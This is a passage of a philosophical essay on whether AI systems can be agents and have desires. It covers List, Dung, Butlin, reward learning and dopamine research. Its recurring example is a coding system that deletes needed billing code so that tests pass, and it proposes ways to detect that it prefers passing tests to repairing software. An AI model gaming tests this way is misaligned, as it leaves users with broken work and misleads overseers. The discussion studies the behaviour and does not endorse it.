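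Computers seem to have no options, because a program's exact state and its input (including any random numbers) fix what it does next. List notes that almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers in a recent survey thought free will compatible with determinism. Some philosophers reconcile the two by dropping the requirement that a free agent could have acted otherwise, as Dennett did when discussing Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List keeps the requirement and thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

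List answers determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose that a toy version of the coding system has two exact internal states, 1 and 2. In either state, the system has seen two tests fail and is looking for another fix. State 1 always leads it to rewrite a line, and state 2 always leads it to delete one. Only one action is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given only that the system is looking for another fix. In general, an action is possible for an agent in a broad state *M* if at least one of the exact states that amount to *M* leads to it. List argues that this broader kind of possibility is the one that matters for choice, because it belongs to the level at which we explain agents.

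A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes on this definition, although its exact spin settles how it lands. So possibilities of this kind are not enough for choice, and List also requires goals and control. A critic may still object that if the system was in state 2, it could not have rewritten the line, and that the second "possibility" only reflects what the broad description leaves out. This objection is serious, but if human brains are deterministic, it applies equally to voters and so gives no reason to treat machines differently from people.

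### What made the difference

List's condition of causal control requires that a mental state made the difference to what the agent did. This means that the agent would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in other, similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" meets both requirements.

An engineer can check whether the goal of getting the tests to pass led the coding system to delete a line of billing code. She could give a copy of the system the same files and ask it only to describe them. If it still deletes the line, the goal wasn't responsible. She could also keep the goal but rename some variables or reword the request. If the system then leaves the line in place, the goal alone doesn't explain the deletion. Engineers can repeat such trials hundreds of times from the same starting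 point, which nobody can do with a voter.

The exact state of the network fails the first test as an explanation, because the system would almost certainly have deleted the line even if one of the network's billions of numbers had been very slightly different. List makes the same point about brains. A particular pattern of firing neurons is too specific to explain why he raised his arm, because many slightly different patterns would have raised it too.

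Davidson's climber is a good check on these tests. He wants to be rid of his companion, and the wish makes him so nervous that he lets go of the rope. His wish passes both tests, if men like him always panic at such thoughts. But he never formed an intention to let go, so List can say that no intention made the difference. This reply works only because an intention is more than a desire. So to claim causal control for a machine, one would have to show that it has something like an intention, perhaps a plan it is carrying out, as well as a goal.

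### Agency in degrees

List allows that agency may be richer in some systems than in others. This idea is central to Chai and Railton's account. They place each agent in a space with seven dimensions, one for each capacity on their list, and decline to rank all agents on a single scale. The capacities also depend on one another. A system can't attach an expected value to an action unless it represents the action and has a goal, and it can't learn from a surprise unless it expected something.

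One of Chai and Railton's examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. They report that its developers thought it played better the more human input they removed. The table compares AlphaZero with three other systems. An asterisk marks a judgement that extends Chai and Railton's list to something they do not discuss.

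| Capacity | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | AlphaZero | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Room temperature* | Map of the room, level of dust | Position on the board* | The task, the files and a record of its steps* |
| Goals | The set temperature* | A clean floor | Winning* | Mostly those that people give it |
| Expected values | None* | Little or none* | Yes, from its own model of the game | Unclear* |
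| Selecting behaviour | On or off, by a fixed rule* | When to start and stop | Yes, including moves new to experts | Yes |
| Planning and monitoring | None* | Slight* | Within a game* | Yes, with sub-goals |
| Learning | None* | Learns the map | Yes, from its own games | Yes, from feedback during a task |
| Autonomy | Runs unattended at someone else's setting* | Starts itself | Learns without human examples | Some latitude over means |

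The thermostat has little more agency than a motion-sensitive light switch, which Chai and Railton say has hardly any. AlphaZero is better than the language agent at working out expected values, but it can only play board games. Chai and Railton think that people need not always set the goals of language agents, since the idea of agency doesn't require it.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, planning, autonomy (starting and learning without someone else's help), efficacy (affecting the world directly) and intentionality (acting for reasons that one can reflect on). A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. One system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts its own activities and AlphaZero doesn't, but AlphaZero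 probably plans further ahead, so by this rule neither is more of an agent than the other.

Dung also distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever produces a food pellet half the time. If it values a pellet at 10, pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Experimenters then give the rat pellets away from the lever and make it ill afterwards, so that the value of a pellet falls to −4. A rat that calculates the value of pressing from the value of a pellet now gets 0.5 × −4 = −2 and stops. A rat that has only stored the value 5 for pressing carries on, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value. Dung calls the first rat's behaviour goal-directed control and the second's habitual control, and notes that experimenters use tests of this kind on real animals. The tests show that "it acts as if it wanted the pellet" can describe behaviour produced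 by two quite different mechanisms.

Dung treats efficacy as a dimension of agency, so he accepts that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has reduced agency. He adds that she scores highly on every other dimension. It would be more natural to say that she has lost much of her power to carry out her decisions but not her ability to make them. The same distinction applies to a language model without tools, which can't delete a file but might still be able to choose which file to delete.

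### Looking at the right level

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require much less of an agent. It must be interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is set by the features that someone chooses to observe.

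Donald Michie's noughts-and-crosses machine MENACE, from the early 1960s, shows how much the level of description can matter. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. An operator shook the box for the current position and played the move of the bead that came out. After a win the operator added beads of the colours MENACE had played, and after a loss removed some, so successful moves became more likely. Anyone watching a single game sees a player with fixed habits. Over a hundred games, MENACE changes how it plays and so seems adaptable. But someone who looks at the beads finds one unchanging rule for adding and removing them.

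This doesn't make adaptability subjective. A tabletop can be smooth to within a millimetre and rough to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and both are facts about the table. We still need a reason for choosing one level over another when we ask whether something is an agent. List proposes choosing the level that best explains the behaviour.

The level also affects whether a chatbot counts as autonomous. If we count only whole messages, a chatbot that waits for a prompt isn't autonomous, but if we count tokens, it is in a sense, because it keeps changing its state hundreds of times after the user has stopped typing. This isn't really what people mean when they wonder whether a machine acts by itself.

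Floridi and Sanders even allow for moral agents without minds. On their account, a program is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold and evil if any action violates it. They separate moral agency from responsibility, so a moral agent need not be answerable for anything. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial written after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) argued that AI had separated successful action from intelligence. He said that language models understand nothing but can learn to get better results, unlike a wave that changes a beach.

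Part of his evidence is out of date. He reported that ChatGPT had failed to name "Laura's mother's only daughter", a puzzle that current models solve easily. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier rejects the claim that these systems lack intelligence, but doubts that they are agents in a useful sense. On van Lier's narrower definition, some things must be "up to" an agent. List's condition of alternative possibilities is an attempt to say what this requires.

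### What this does to the argument from appetite

According to the argument from appetite, an agent acts from wants of its own, and a machine has none. If wants are functional desires, then on List's account any machine that represents outcomes and guides its behavior by them does have wants. They are the machine's own in the sense that they are inside it and control what it does, no matter who put them there. Floridi and Sanders would instead deny that an agent must act from wants of its own, because they don't require an agent to have any mental states.

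A system that sits idle until somebody types a request may still seem too passive to be an agent. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that such machines act only as partners in collaborations that humans start and supervise. List replies that an agent can be dormant part of the time, as a hibernating animal is, and that he claims only that the system is an agent while it is choosing. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The person who launched it would not be making its decisions.

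For List, the agent is the whole system that the computer runs, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. This is an answer to Barandiaran and Almendros, who had trouble saying whether the system was the text, the network or the hardware. But List's answer identifies the system only by what it does, so it doesn't meet the 2009 demand that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings.

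### Thermostats, tentacles and companies

This view may count too many things as agents. If a thermostat qualifies, calling the coding system an agent doesn't tell us much. Engineers already apply the word "agent" to almost any program that takes in information and does something. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Montreal, sees a tension between such uses and what philosophers mean by the word.

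List would not count a thermostat as an agent, because he thinks we should credit a system with choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than leaving them out. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made from two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. That mechanism fully explains the thermostat's behaviour without reference to a desire.

List says the same about a simple chess computer, but less convincingly. He suggests we could describe it as a device that goes from each position to one fixed next position. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write that description out in full. The short version is that the computer plays the move with the highest score, which reintroduces the goal. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this. Dennett's favourite example was a chess program, and Dung counts chess engines as minimally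 goal-directed. List would do better to agree with them and say that a chess computer is a very narrow kind of agent.

*From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions although they are not agents, which is a good reason to think that the conditions are too weak. The test of best explanation is stricter, because we usually explain what a tentacle does by what the octopus is hunting rather than by a goal of its own. An opponent can't exclude the coding system in the same way, because what the programmer wants doesn't explain why the system deleted that particular line.

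Being part of a larger agent doesn't rule out being an agent. Chai and Railton say that an organised group can be an agent and also consist of agents. List, too, treats companies as agents, because economists explain what firms do by their aim of making a profit. A company may cut its prices to drive out a rival, and continue with that plan after everyone who devised it has left. It has no body to feed and presumably feels nothing, so people who accept that companies act will find it hard to object to machine agency on either ground. They can still object that a company's goals ultimately depend on what the people in it want, whereas the coding system has no people in it.

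The best reply to the objection that this view makes agency too easy to attain is probably to accept it for the lowest grades of agency. Calling a robot vacuum cleaner an agent commits us to very little, and we can still ask whether it plans, learns or reflects. But knowing that a machine is an agent then no longer tells us much about how we should treat it. To decide that, we have to look in detail at what kind of agent it is.

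### Is the goal only in the observer's eye?

A related objection is that a description's usefulness to an observer isn't a fact about the system it describes. Biologists sometimes find it useful to say that genes want to spread copies of themselves, without believing that genes have desires. List can exclude genes because population geneticists make the same predictions with equations about how common each gene is. But he also says that a system may count as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible", and what is feasible depends on who is explaining. A future engineer with better instruments might explain the coding system without mentioning its goals, and it would be odd if her success stopped it from being an agent.

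Under List's distinction between evidence and definition, the engineer's success would remove one reason for believing the system has goals, but not the goals themselves. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something if they didn't see that many different movements, such as a phone call or a signature, would have placed the same order.

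Dung also holds that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone interprets them. Dennett had suggested making this precise by counting a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data, even if nobody ever notices it. For example, the digits 01 repeated five hundred times form a thousand-digit string that we can describe in a few words, while a random string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. Chess moves also show such a pattern. Picking out one of 30 equally likely moves takes about 4.9 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If knowing that the player wants to win narrows the likely moves to four, 2 bits are usually enough.

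We can also test one goal against another. The coding system may have aimed to repair the billing software or only to make the tests pass. Both goals predict the same edits unless the software needs a line that no test checks. The deletion in the billing case fits the goal of passing the tests, but the system could also have mistaken a necessary line for a duplicate. An engineer could set up many such cases and, in half of them, add a test that checks the necessary line. If the system removes necessary lines mainly when no test would catch it, then it is aiming to pass the tests.

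Such a result would also count against a claim in *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, which denies that current AI systems are genuine agents, partly because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. The system would have acquired its preference for passing tests over repairing software in training, against its makers' wishes. That preference might still be rigid, but nobody would have programmed it, and the makers couldn't discover it by reading their own instructions.

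### Having a goal without minding

Boden and Noë would probably consider all this irrelevant, because nothing matters to the coding system. Dung partly agrees, saying that a system can be minimally goal-directed without its interests mattering to it in a morally relevant sense. He thinks agency and moral importance are separate questions. List similarly separates agency from consciousness.

This defence of machine agency relies on a distinction we already make between acting and caring, though it can look like an evasion because it leaves out what made agency interesting. Someone in a deep depression may feel that nothing matters and still get up to pay the electricity bill before the office closes. She is acting, and we explain what she does by her aim of paying on time. A critic can answer that things used to matter to her, and that her habit of paying bills dates from then. That may be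 true, but it concerns how she came to have her aims and doesn't show that she has to care about the bill in order to pay it.

Dung mentions one way a goal might come to matter to a system, and it makes no appeal to feeling. One may hold that if a being can reflect on its goals and decide to endorse them, it comes to care about them. Dung does not commit himself to this view. A language agent can write that it has considered its goal and stands by it. Before treating that statement as endorsement, we would want to know whether the system could have rejected the goal, and whether it would then have stopped pursuing it.

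## The view that learning from reward is a form of wanting

A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, and most people would say that it wants the biscuit. Engineers train many machines in roughly the same way, with a number as the reward. Some philosophers think such training can make a machine an agent, and a few think it can give the machine desires. "Appetite" again means functional desire, but these philosophers mostly ask how a system came to behave as it does, whereas List and Dennett ask what best explains its behaviour now.

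### How value spreads backwards from a reward

Suppose a program controls a character in a small computer game. The character starts in a hall, which leads to a landing with a door. Going through the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the round. The program starts without this information, so it tries moves at random.

For each place, the program stores a number called its value, which estimates how much reward will follow from there. After each move it revises the value of the place the character has just left:

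V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the old value of that place, r is the reward for the move, and V′ is the value of the place the character has reached. The learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Engineers call the part in brackets the temporal-difference error. It is positive when a move turns out better than estimated and negative when it turns out worse.

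Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at 0. The first time the character goes through the door, the landing's value rises to 0 + 0.5(1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. In the next round, walking from the hall to the landing still brings no reward, but the landing now has a value of 0.5, so the hall's value rises to 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. If the character keeps taking this route, the landing's value approaches 1 and the hall's approaches 0.9.

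If the hall also has a cupboard, with a coin inside that is worth 0.2 and ends the round, then before the program has found the door it values opening the cupboard more than walking to the landing, because 0.2 is more than 0.9 × 0. After one trip through the door, the walk is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the program prefers it even though the walk itself brings no reward. (Q-learning instead stores a value for each move in each place, so it works for a program that has no model of where its moves lead.) *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) illustrates the same distinction between reward and value with coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to the coffee.

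### Dretske's bird and Butlin's objection

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that agency depends on learning. He defined action as behaviour governed by thought, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the definition with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it palatable, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking partly because it goes together with red pellets. For Dretske, this means the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it and acts on that belief.

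Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that a full defence would need more. He himself objects that Dretske's test lets in too much even with the learning requirement. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. After each picture, an algorithm adjusted the network to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pandas, and because of that correlation it came to produce the label "panda". AlexNet therefore passes Dretske's test, but it isn't pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a function but isn't an agent.

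Butlin thinks AlexNet differs from the game program in what its learning responds to. AlexNet's feedback was the right answer for the picture it had just received, and its own answer had no effect on which picture came next. The game program never receives the right answer. It gets a reward and a new position, which depends on the move it made, so it does well only if it learns which moves lead to places where reward is available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if two conditions hold:

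- Learning helps to explain why it responds to different inputs with different outputs.
- That learning takes account of how outputs change later inputs, and its function is to bring about more of a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

A robot whose designer programmed it with the quickest way through a maze does not meet this view's conditions, because it learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not meet them either, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the program can do next.

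Copies are a harder case. Engineers could record the trained game program's moves and use them as labelled examples for a second network, which would then play in the same way. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, because its training only matched moves to positions and did not depend on where the moves led. He also thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away. This is hard to believe if the replica's first act is to jump out of the way of a bus. Butlin insists on history because he wants to explain how an agent can fail at something. A heart can fail because past hearts survived by pumping, and he thinks that learning similarly sets a standard for a whole system. But the replica surely fails if the bus hits it, whatever its past. The second network might also come to represent where each move leads in order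 to predict the recorded moves well, as a language model may come to represent a chessboard. Its history would then be a weak reason for saying that it doesn't act.

Some reward learners build a model of where each move leads and what reward it brings, and search ahead through this model before moving. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. If someone bricks up the door and opens another beyond the cupboard, a program that only stores values has to learn new ones by trial and error, but a program with a model can work out the new route as soon as the model includes the new door. It heads for the cupboard because the cupboard leads to the door and the door brings reward, which is fairly close to Davidson's combination of a favourable attitude and a belief.

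*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that every agent must have a similar ability, namely to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that standard, the program that only stores values is not an agent. Butlin's lower requirement seems better for minimal agency, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit is still doing something.

### Why language agents may act without desiring

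Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. During that training, the model's guess about the next word has no effect on which text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for what that word makes possible later. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but by then this kind of training is over.

He judges systems with more training or more machinery differently. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a 2024 paper in which he goes through four cases. A chatbot with no further training is borderline. A chatbot also trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings is an agent, although the training scores replies to single prompts and not whole conversations. The 25 characters of Smallville, a simulated town, are agents too. A language model generates each character's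 next action using a record of that character's memories and goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a type of language agent built to evaluate its own attempts and use the results next time. The coding system in the billing example should also qualify, provided its training rewarded whole series of edits that ended in passing tests. Like the walk to the landing, opening a file earns no reward in such training but can lead to one.

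Butlin nevertheless thinks that existing language agents probably have no desires. He relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a mental state that makes him turn on radios. Radioman sees nothing good in doing so, and the state is isolated from everything else he cares about. Butlin concludes that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, as well as representing a goal and causing behaviour that achieves it. The agent must also have acquired the desire through a process that tends to make its desires fit together. People's desires change when they conflict or lead to frustration, but the Smallville characters have goals that their designers wrote, and the characters don't revise those goals when they reflect on their memories.

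Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini disagree, arguing that most leading theories of mind imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, a claim also made in the post *AI Wellbeing*. On their view, a sceptic needs an independent reason for adding further conditions. The Radioman case does not provide a very strong one. He seems to have no *reason* to turn on radios, but it is less clear that he has no desire to, and Davidson counted even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint as a favourable attitude. Butlin can allow for an occasional isolated desire, because his condition is about how an agent generally acquires its desires. A simple reward learner partly meets that condition, since a single reward signal shapes everything it values, but unlike a language agent, it has no explicit representation of its goal.

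### Treating something as a reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder defended a theory more favourable to machines, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. Desire is connected with action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder held that only the connection with reward makes something a desire. On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. This means that representing the thing as happening tends to contribute to a learning signal, which strengthens or weakens the agent's dispositions.

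In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the theory with examples of rewards that don't involve action or don't involve pleasure. Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but are delighted by sunshine and saddened by rain. Sunshine seems to be a reward for them although they can't act to get it. In a 1991 study, hospital patients addicted to heroin could earn a further dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Tan infers that a reward needs neither action nor pleasure, so the learning signal must be what makes it a reward.

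That doesn't quite follow. We can tell that sunshine is a reward for the Weather Watchers because they enjoy it, and that morphine is one for the patients because they work for it. The cases show that either sign can be missing, but not that both can. Perhaps a desire needs at least one of these signs, either in addition to a learning signal or instead of one. Tan replies that the learning signal explains both the enjoyment and the effort, much as gold's atomic structure explains how it looks and behaves.

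Neuroscience supports this reply to some extent. In the 1990s researchers found that the firing of certain brain cells that release dopamine closely matches the temporal-difference error: the cells respond when events turn out better or worse than expected. In an experiment that Tan reports, rats heard a tone and then received electrical stimulation of dopamine areas of the brain. Their hearing regions reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. Haas adds that reward affects what people look at, attend to and choose, and even whether they remember to do something later. Participants in one study were better at remembering when money depended on it, and people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, tend to be worse at it.

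These findings are good evidence that human motivation relies on something like the update in the game, but weaker evidence that the update is enough for desire. Similarly, the resemblance between a torpedo's swings and a patient's tremor didn't show that the torpedo had the patient's purposes. Haas calls the process valuation and says it happens automatically, below the level of the person. She hopes it will help philosophers understand desire, but she doesn't equate the two.

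On Schroeder's theory, the game program might still count as desiring to go through the door even after it stops learning from doing so. Once the landing's value has reached 1, going through the door produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, so the program learns nothing from it. But the reward still contributes to the learning signal, because the error would be −1 without it. Similarly, someone who gets the coffee they expect every morning still wants it, and would notice if it didn't come.

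It is harder to show that the program represents the door. A separate piece of the game's code checks where the character is and sends the program the number 1. The program may contain only a list of places and their values, with nothing that stands for going through a door. Tan concludes that actor-critic systems, in which one part selects actions and another evaluates them, can plausibly have desires, because they meaningfully represent things as rewards. The case would be strongest for a system that recognised the door from the image on the screen and used this to produce its own learning signal. A system that only receives a number from outside fits the theory less well.

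### Whose number is it?

Haas points out that researchers design a machine's reward to communicate what they want it to achieve. If the programmer changed the door's reward from 1 to −1, the same program would learn to avoid the door. No one sets an animal's reward this way. An apple gives an animal a taste, and something in the animal has to make that taste count as good. How it does so is still in dispute. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn some sensations into rewards, and people may also reward themselves for progress toward goals they set, such as getting married.

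This contrast is partly about where a goal came from, though Dennett's comparison of the survival robot with our genes suggests that a goal's origin doesn't settle whose goal it is. The contrast is also about whether the reward comes from inside or outside the learner. In reinforcement learning theory, the environment is everything the learner can't arbitrarily control, and Haas notes that this can include parts of the learner's own body. A rat's hunger might then be as external to the learner as the door's reward is to the game program. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference, and the source of reward also depends on the frame. If we draw the boundary around the network alone, its reward comes from outside, but if we include the code that scores it, the whole system rewards itself.

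Counting the source of reward as part of the agent clearly makes sense for a rat, because the parts that make food rewarding are inside its body. The program that scores a language model during training usually stays with the company that trained it. An argument that the model has wants of its own should therefore rest on what training changed inside the model, not on the reward. Engineers could build machines that contain the source of their rewards, perhaps tied to the condition of their bodies.

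### When the learning stops

Engineers often stop updating a network when they release it. If desiring something means treating it as a reward, and treating it as a reward means being disposed to learn from it, then a network that can no longer learn seems to have lost its desires. Butlin holds that agency, however, develops gradually as learning comes to explain more of what a system does, and that it persists after learning stops because the system's outputs still result from the right kind of process.

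Butlin is more convincing on this point. Suppose a drug stopped a woman's brain from changing in response to any reward after midnight. At breakfast she would presumably still want coffee, grind the beans and be annoyed to find the milk gone. Haas likewise notes that past valuations can guide a choice without a new valuation. Tan cites severe Parkinson's disease, in which the loss of dopamine cells can leave people unable to move, as evidence that voluntary action needs the reward system. But dopamine also affects movement directly, so the paralysis doesn't show that people stop wanting things when they stop learning from rewards.

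Systems differ in what remains after training. If the door stops giving a reward, a frozen game program that only stores values will keep walking to it forever, which looks more like an unbreakable habit than like wanting a reward. The post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* proposes a more demanding standard, on which a system wants something "in the behaviourist sense" if it keeps turning back towards the same target despite obstacles. The frozen program would fail to meet this standard as soon as someone put a new wall in front of the door. The coding system does better even if its network is fixed, because its record of the task keeps changing. When its first edit broke two other tests, it undid the edit and tried something else. This doesn't settle whether trained language models have stable preferences beyond the current task.

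### Clubs, corporations and AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, learned to play Go partly by reinforcement learning and pursued wins relentlessly, but few people think it cared about winning. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, offers an explanation. It builds on Dennett's 2017 suggestion, which draws on Terrence Deacon's work, that a genuine mind needs parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. Deacon argues that more complex purposes develop in nature from physical processes that help to keep each other going. AlphaGo's parts want nothing, so on this view AlphaGo has nothing at stake in its games.

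The talk compares a typical corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation that replaces an accountant still aims at profit, but a club's aims come from what its members want, so they shift when someone joins or leaves. A club is also harder to fool. False numbers in a spreadsheet might convince a corporation that it was making money, but anyone deceiving a club would have to satisfy each member separately. AlphaGo resembles the corporation because its goal is tied to a single signal that the game has been won.

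This plausibly explains why people's wants connect with so many parts of their lives, but it doesn't show that a system with one central goal has no goal. A corporation deceived by its spreadsheet was still trying to make a profit. People are open to similar tricks, since heroin produces many of the effects of a reward without anything good having happened. The comparison with the club is also hard to apply to a brain, because losing one brain cell presumably changes a person's aims no more than replacing one accountant changes a corporation's. The parts that matter may be larger, such as the systems behind hunger, fear and affection. A machine could also have several competing reward systems, but they would have to sustain themselves by their own activity, as living parts do. According to the talk, a non-biological system could in principle do this, so its objection is to machines like AlphaGo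 and perhaps to present language models.

### What AlphaZero cannot learn to want

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* accepts that AlphaZero has a desire, but argues that no amount of chess practice could turn it into a general agent. The argument starts from the difference between belief and desire that Anscombe's two lists illustrate. Someone who thinks it is raining can look out of the window and correct her belief if it is wrong, but nothing she sees there can show that she ought to want rain. An agent can therefore learn new beliefs by itself, whereas a new desire must come from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

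If no move in the game ever earned a reward and every value started at 0, every value update would give 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. The program would not come to prefer any room, however many times it visited them all. The landing acquired its value only because the door already had a reward.

The paper calls a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire for the salad. AlphaZero desires to arrange pieces in a winning position on a digital board. This can produce a desire to move a particular pawn, but no desire for anything beyond the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

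This limits what a machine can come to want by itself, but it doesn't prevent the machine from being an agent. It also leaves a large exception for outside influence, which includes training. A language agent trained on thousands of different tasks may acquire a general disposition to do what users ask. Combined with a request, that disposition can produce the goal of fixing a test, booking a flight or finding someone to play chess with. The paper argues that its conclusion is good news about the risks of AI because a general agent is unlikely to appear unless somebody means to build one, but this is less reassuring when companies are trying to do so.

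It is also easy to misjudge how general a learned desire is. In an example from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a computer earns points when its character rescues sheep in a maze, and it learns to avoid a wolf that would kill the character. Tegmark says the computer has acquired a desire to preserve itself. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* replies that it has only learned which sequence of moves gets the best score, and that it wouldn't avoid other predators. Engineers could test that prediction by putting a bear in the maze. A system trained in one maze with one wolf would probably walk into the bear, while one trained in thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator might keep away, even if both had earned the same points for each sheep.

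## Does wanting have to be felt?

A woman in dreamless sleep still wants her daughter to pass an exam, so hardly anyone thinks that people must feel a want for as long as they have it. The dispute is about whether something that never feels anything could have wants at all. In this section, "appetite" can mean either felt desire or functional desire, because the question is whether functional desire can exist without felt desire.

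Sartre has to say that wanting must be felt, because he thinks a shortage becomes a desire only when someone is conscious of it. Anyone else who argues that machines aren't agents because they aren't conscious has to say the same. List, Dung and others who accept functional desire as enough have to say that wanting need not be felt. If they are wrong, the coding system never wanted the tests to pass, even if assuming that it did predicts its edits well.

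Felt desire is also different from pleasure. A smoker can crave a cigarette that she knows she won't enjoy. If wanting something mainly meant enjoying it or expecting to enjoy it, machines would be poor candidates for wanting, since few people believe that machines enjoy anything. Neuroscientists have tested in rats whether wanting and enjoyment go together.

### Rats that liked sugar but didn't eat

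Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that it produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, though he later gave up this view. If he had been right, a rat without dopamine would ignore food because it no longer tasted good. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this by looking at how such rats react to tastes.

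Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine-carrying nerve fibres, and gave ten others the same injection without the poison. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they typically starve in front of a full dish, so the experimenters fed them through a stomach tube. They wanted to know whether liking survives when wanting has gone, so they reported results only for the 12 rats that ate nothing by themselves in the 17 days after surgery. The rats' failure to eat was therefore a condition for including them, not a result.

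Each rat also had a thin tube leading into its mouth, so it could taste something without approaching it. Once a day for nine days, the experimenters pumped in a millilitre of weak sugar solution, strong sugar solution or bitter quinine while a camera filmed the rat's face from below. They played the film in slow motion and counted the rat's reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and they gape and rub their chins when they taste something bitter. Afterwards the experimenters measured how much dopamine remained in two regions deep in the brain, the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens. In this table, each smaller group is part of the one above it.

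| Rats | Average loss in the neostriatum | Average loss in the nucleus accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 90% | 74% |
| The 8 with over 98% loss in the neostriatum | 98.8% | 85.0% |
| The 3 with over 99% loss in both regions | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The 12 rats showed about as many signs of pleasure at sugar as the healthy rats and, like them, showed more for the stronger solution. The group of eight averaged more than the healthy rats, at 5.9 against 3.3. Only three rats had lost nearly all the dopamine in both regions, so the evidence about complete loss is limited, but the larger groups show no sign that liking declines as dopamine loss increases. An earlier study by the same laboratory, *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), had suggested the same, with an average dopamine loss of about 85 per cent.

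These reactions might have been reflexes. The brainstem can produce them without the higher parts of the brain, so the rats might have made them without feeling any pleasure. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave the rats a new taste they liked, and then an injection that made them ill. The rats began to gape at the taste, a change that depends on the higher parts of the brain, which makes the reflex explanation unlikely. The result also complicates the reward theory of desire, at least for anyone who identifies the theory's learning signal with dopamine, because the rats still learned new dislikes after they had stopped seeking food.

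An animal can also want food more without liking it more. When researchers electrically stimulate a rat's lateral hypothalamus, the rat eats greedily, but its face shows no more pleasure in the food than before, and if anything more disgust. Berridge and Robinson conclude that dopamine is needed for "wanting", which makes a reward attractive, but not for "liking". They put both words in quotation marks because they don't assume that either process is conscious.

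The experiments are good evidence that wanting isn't a kind of pleasure, so a machine's inability to enjoy anything wouldn't show that it wants nothing. But the experiments don't show that wanting can occur without being felt, since the stimulated rats may well have felt a powerful urge to eat.

### Squeezing harder for an unseen prize

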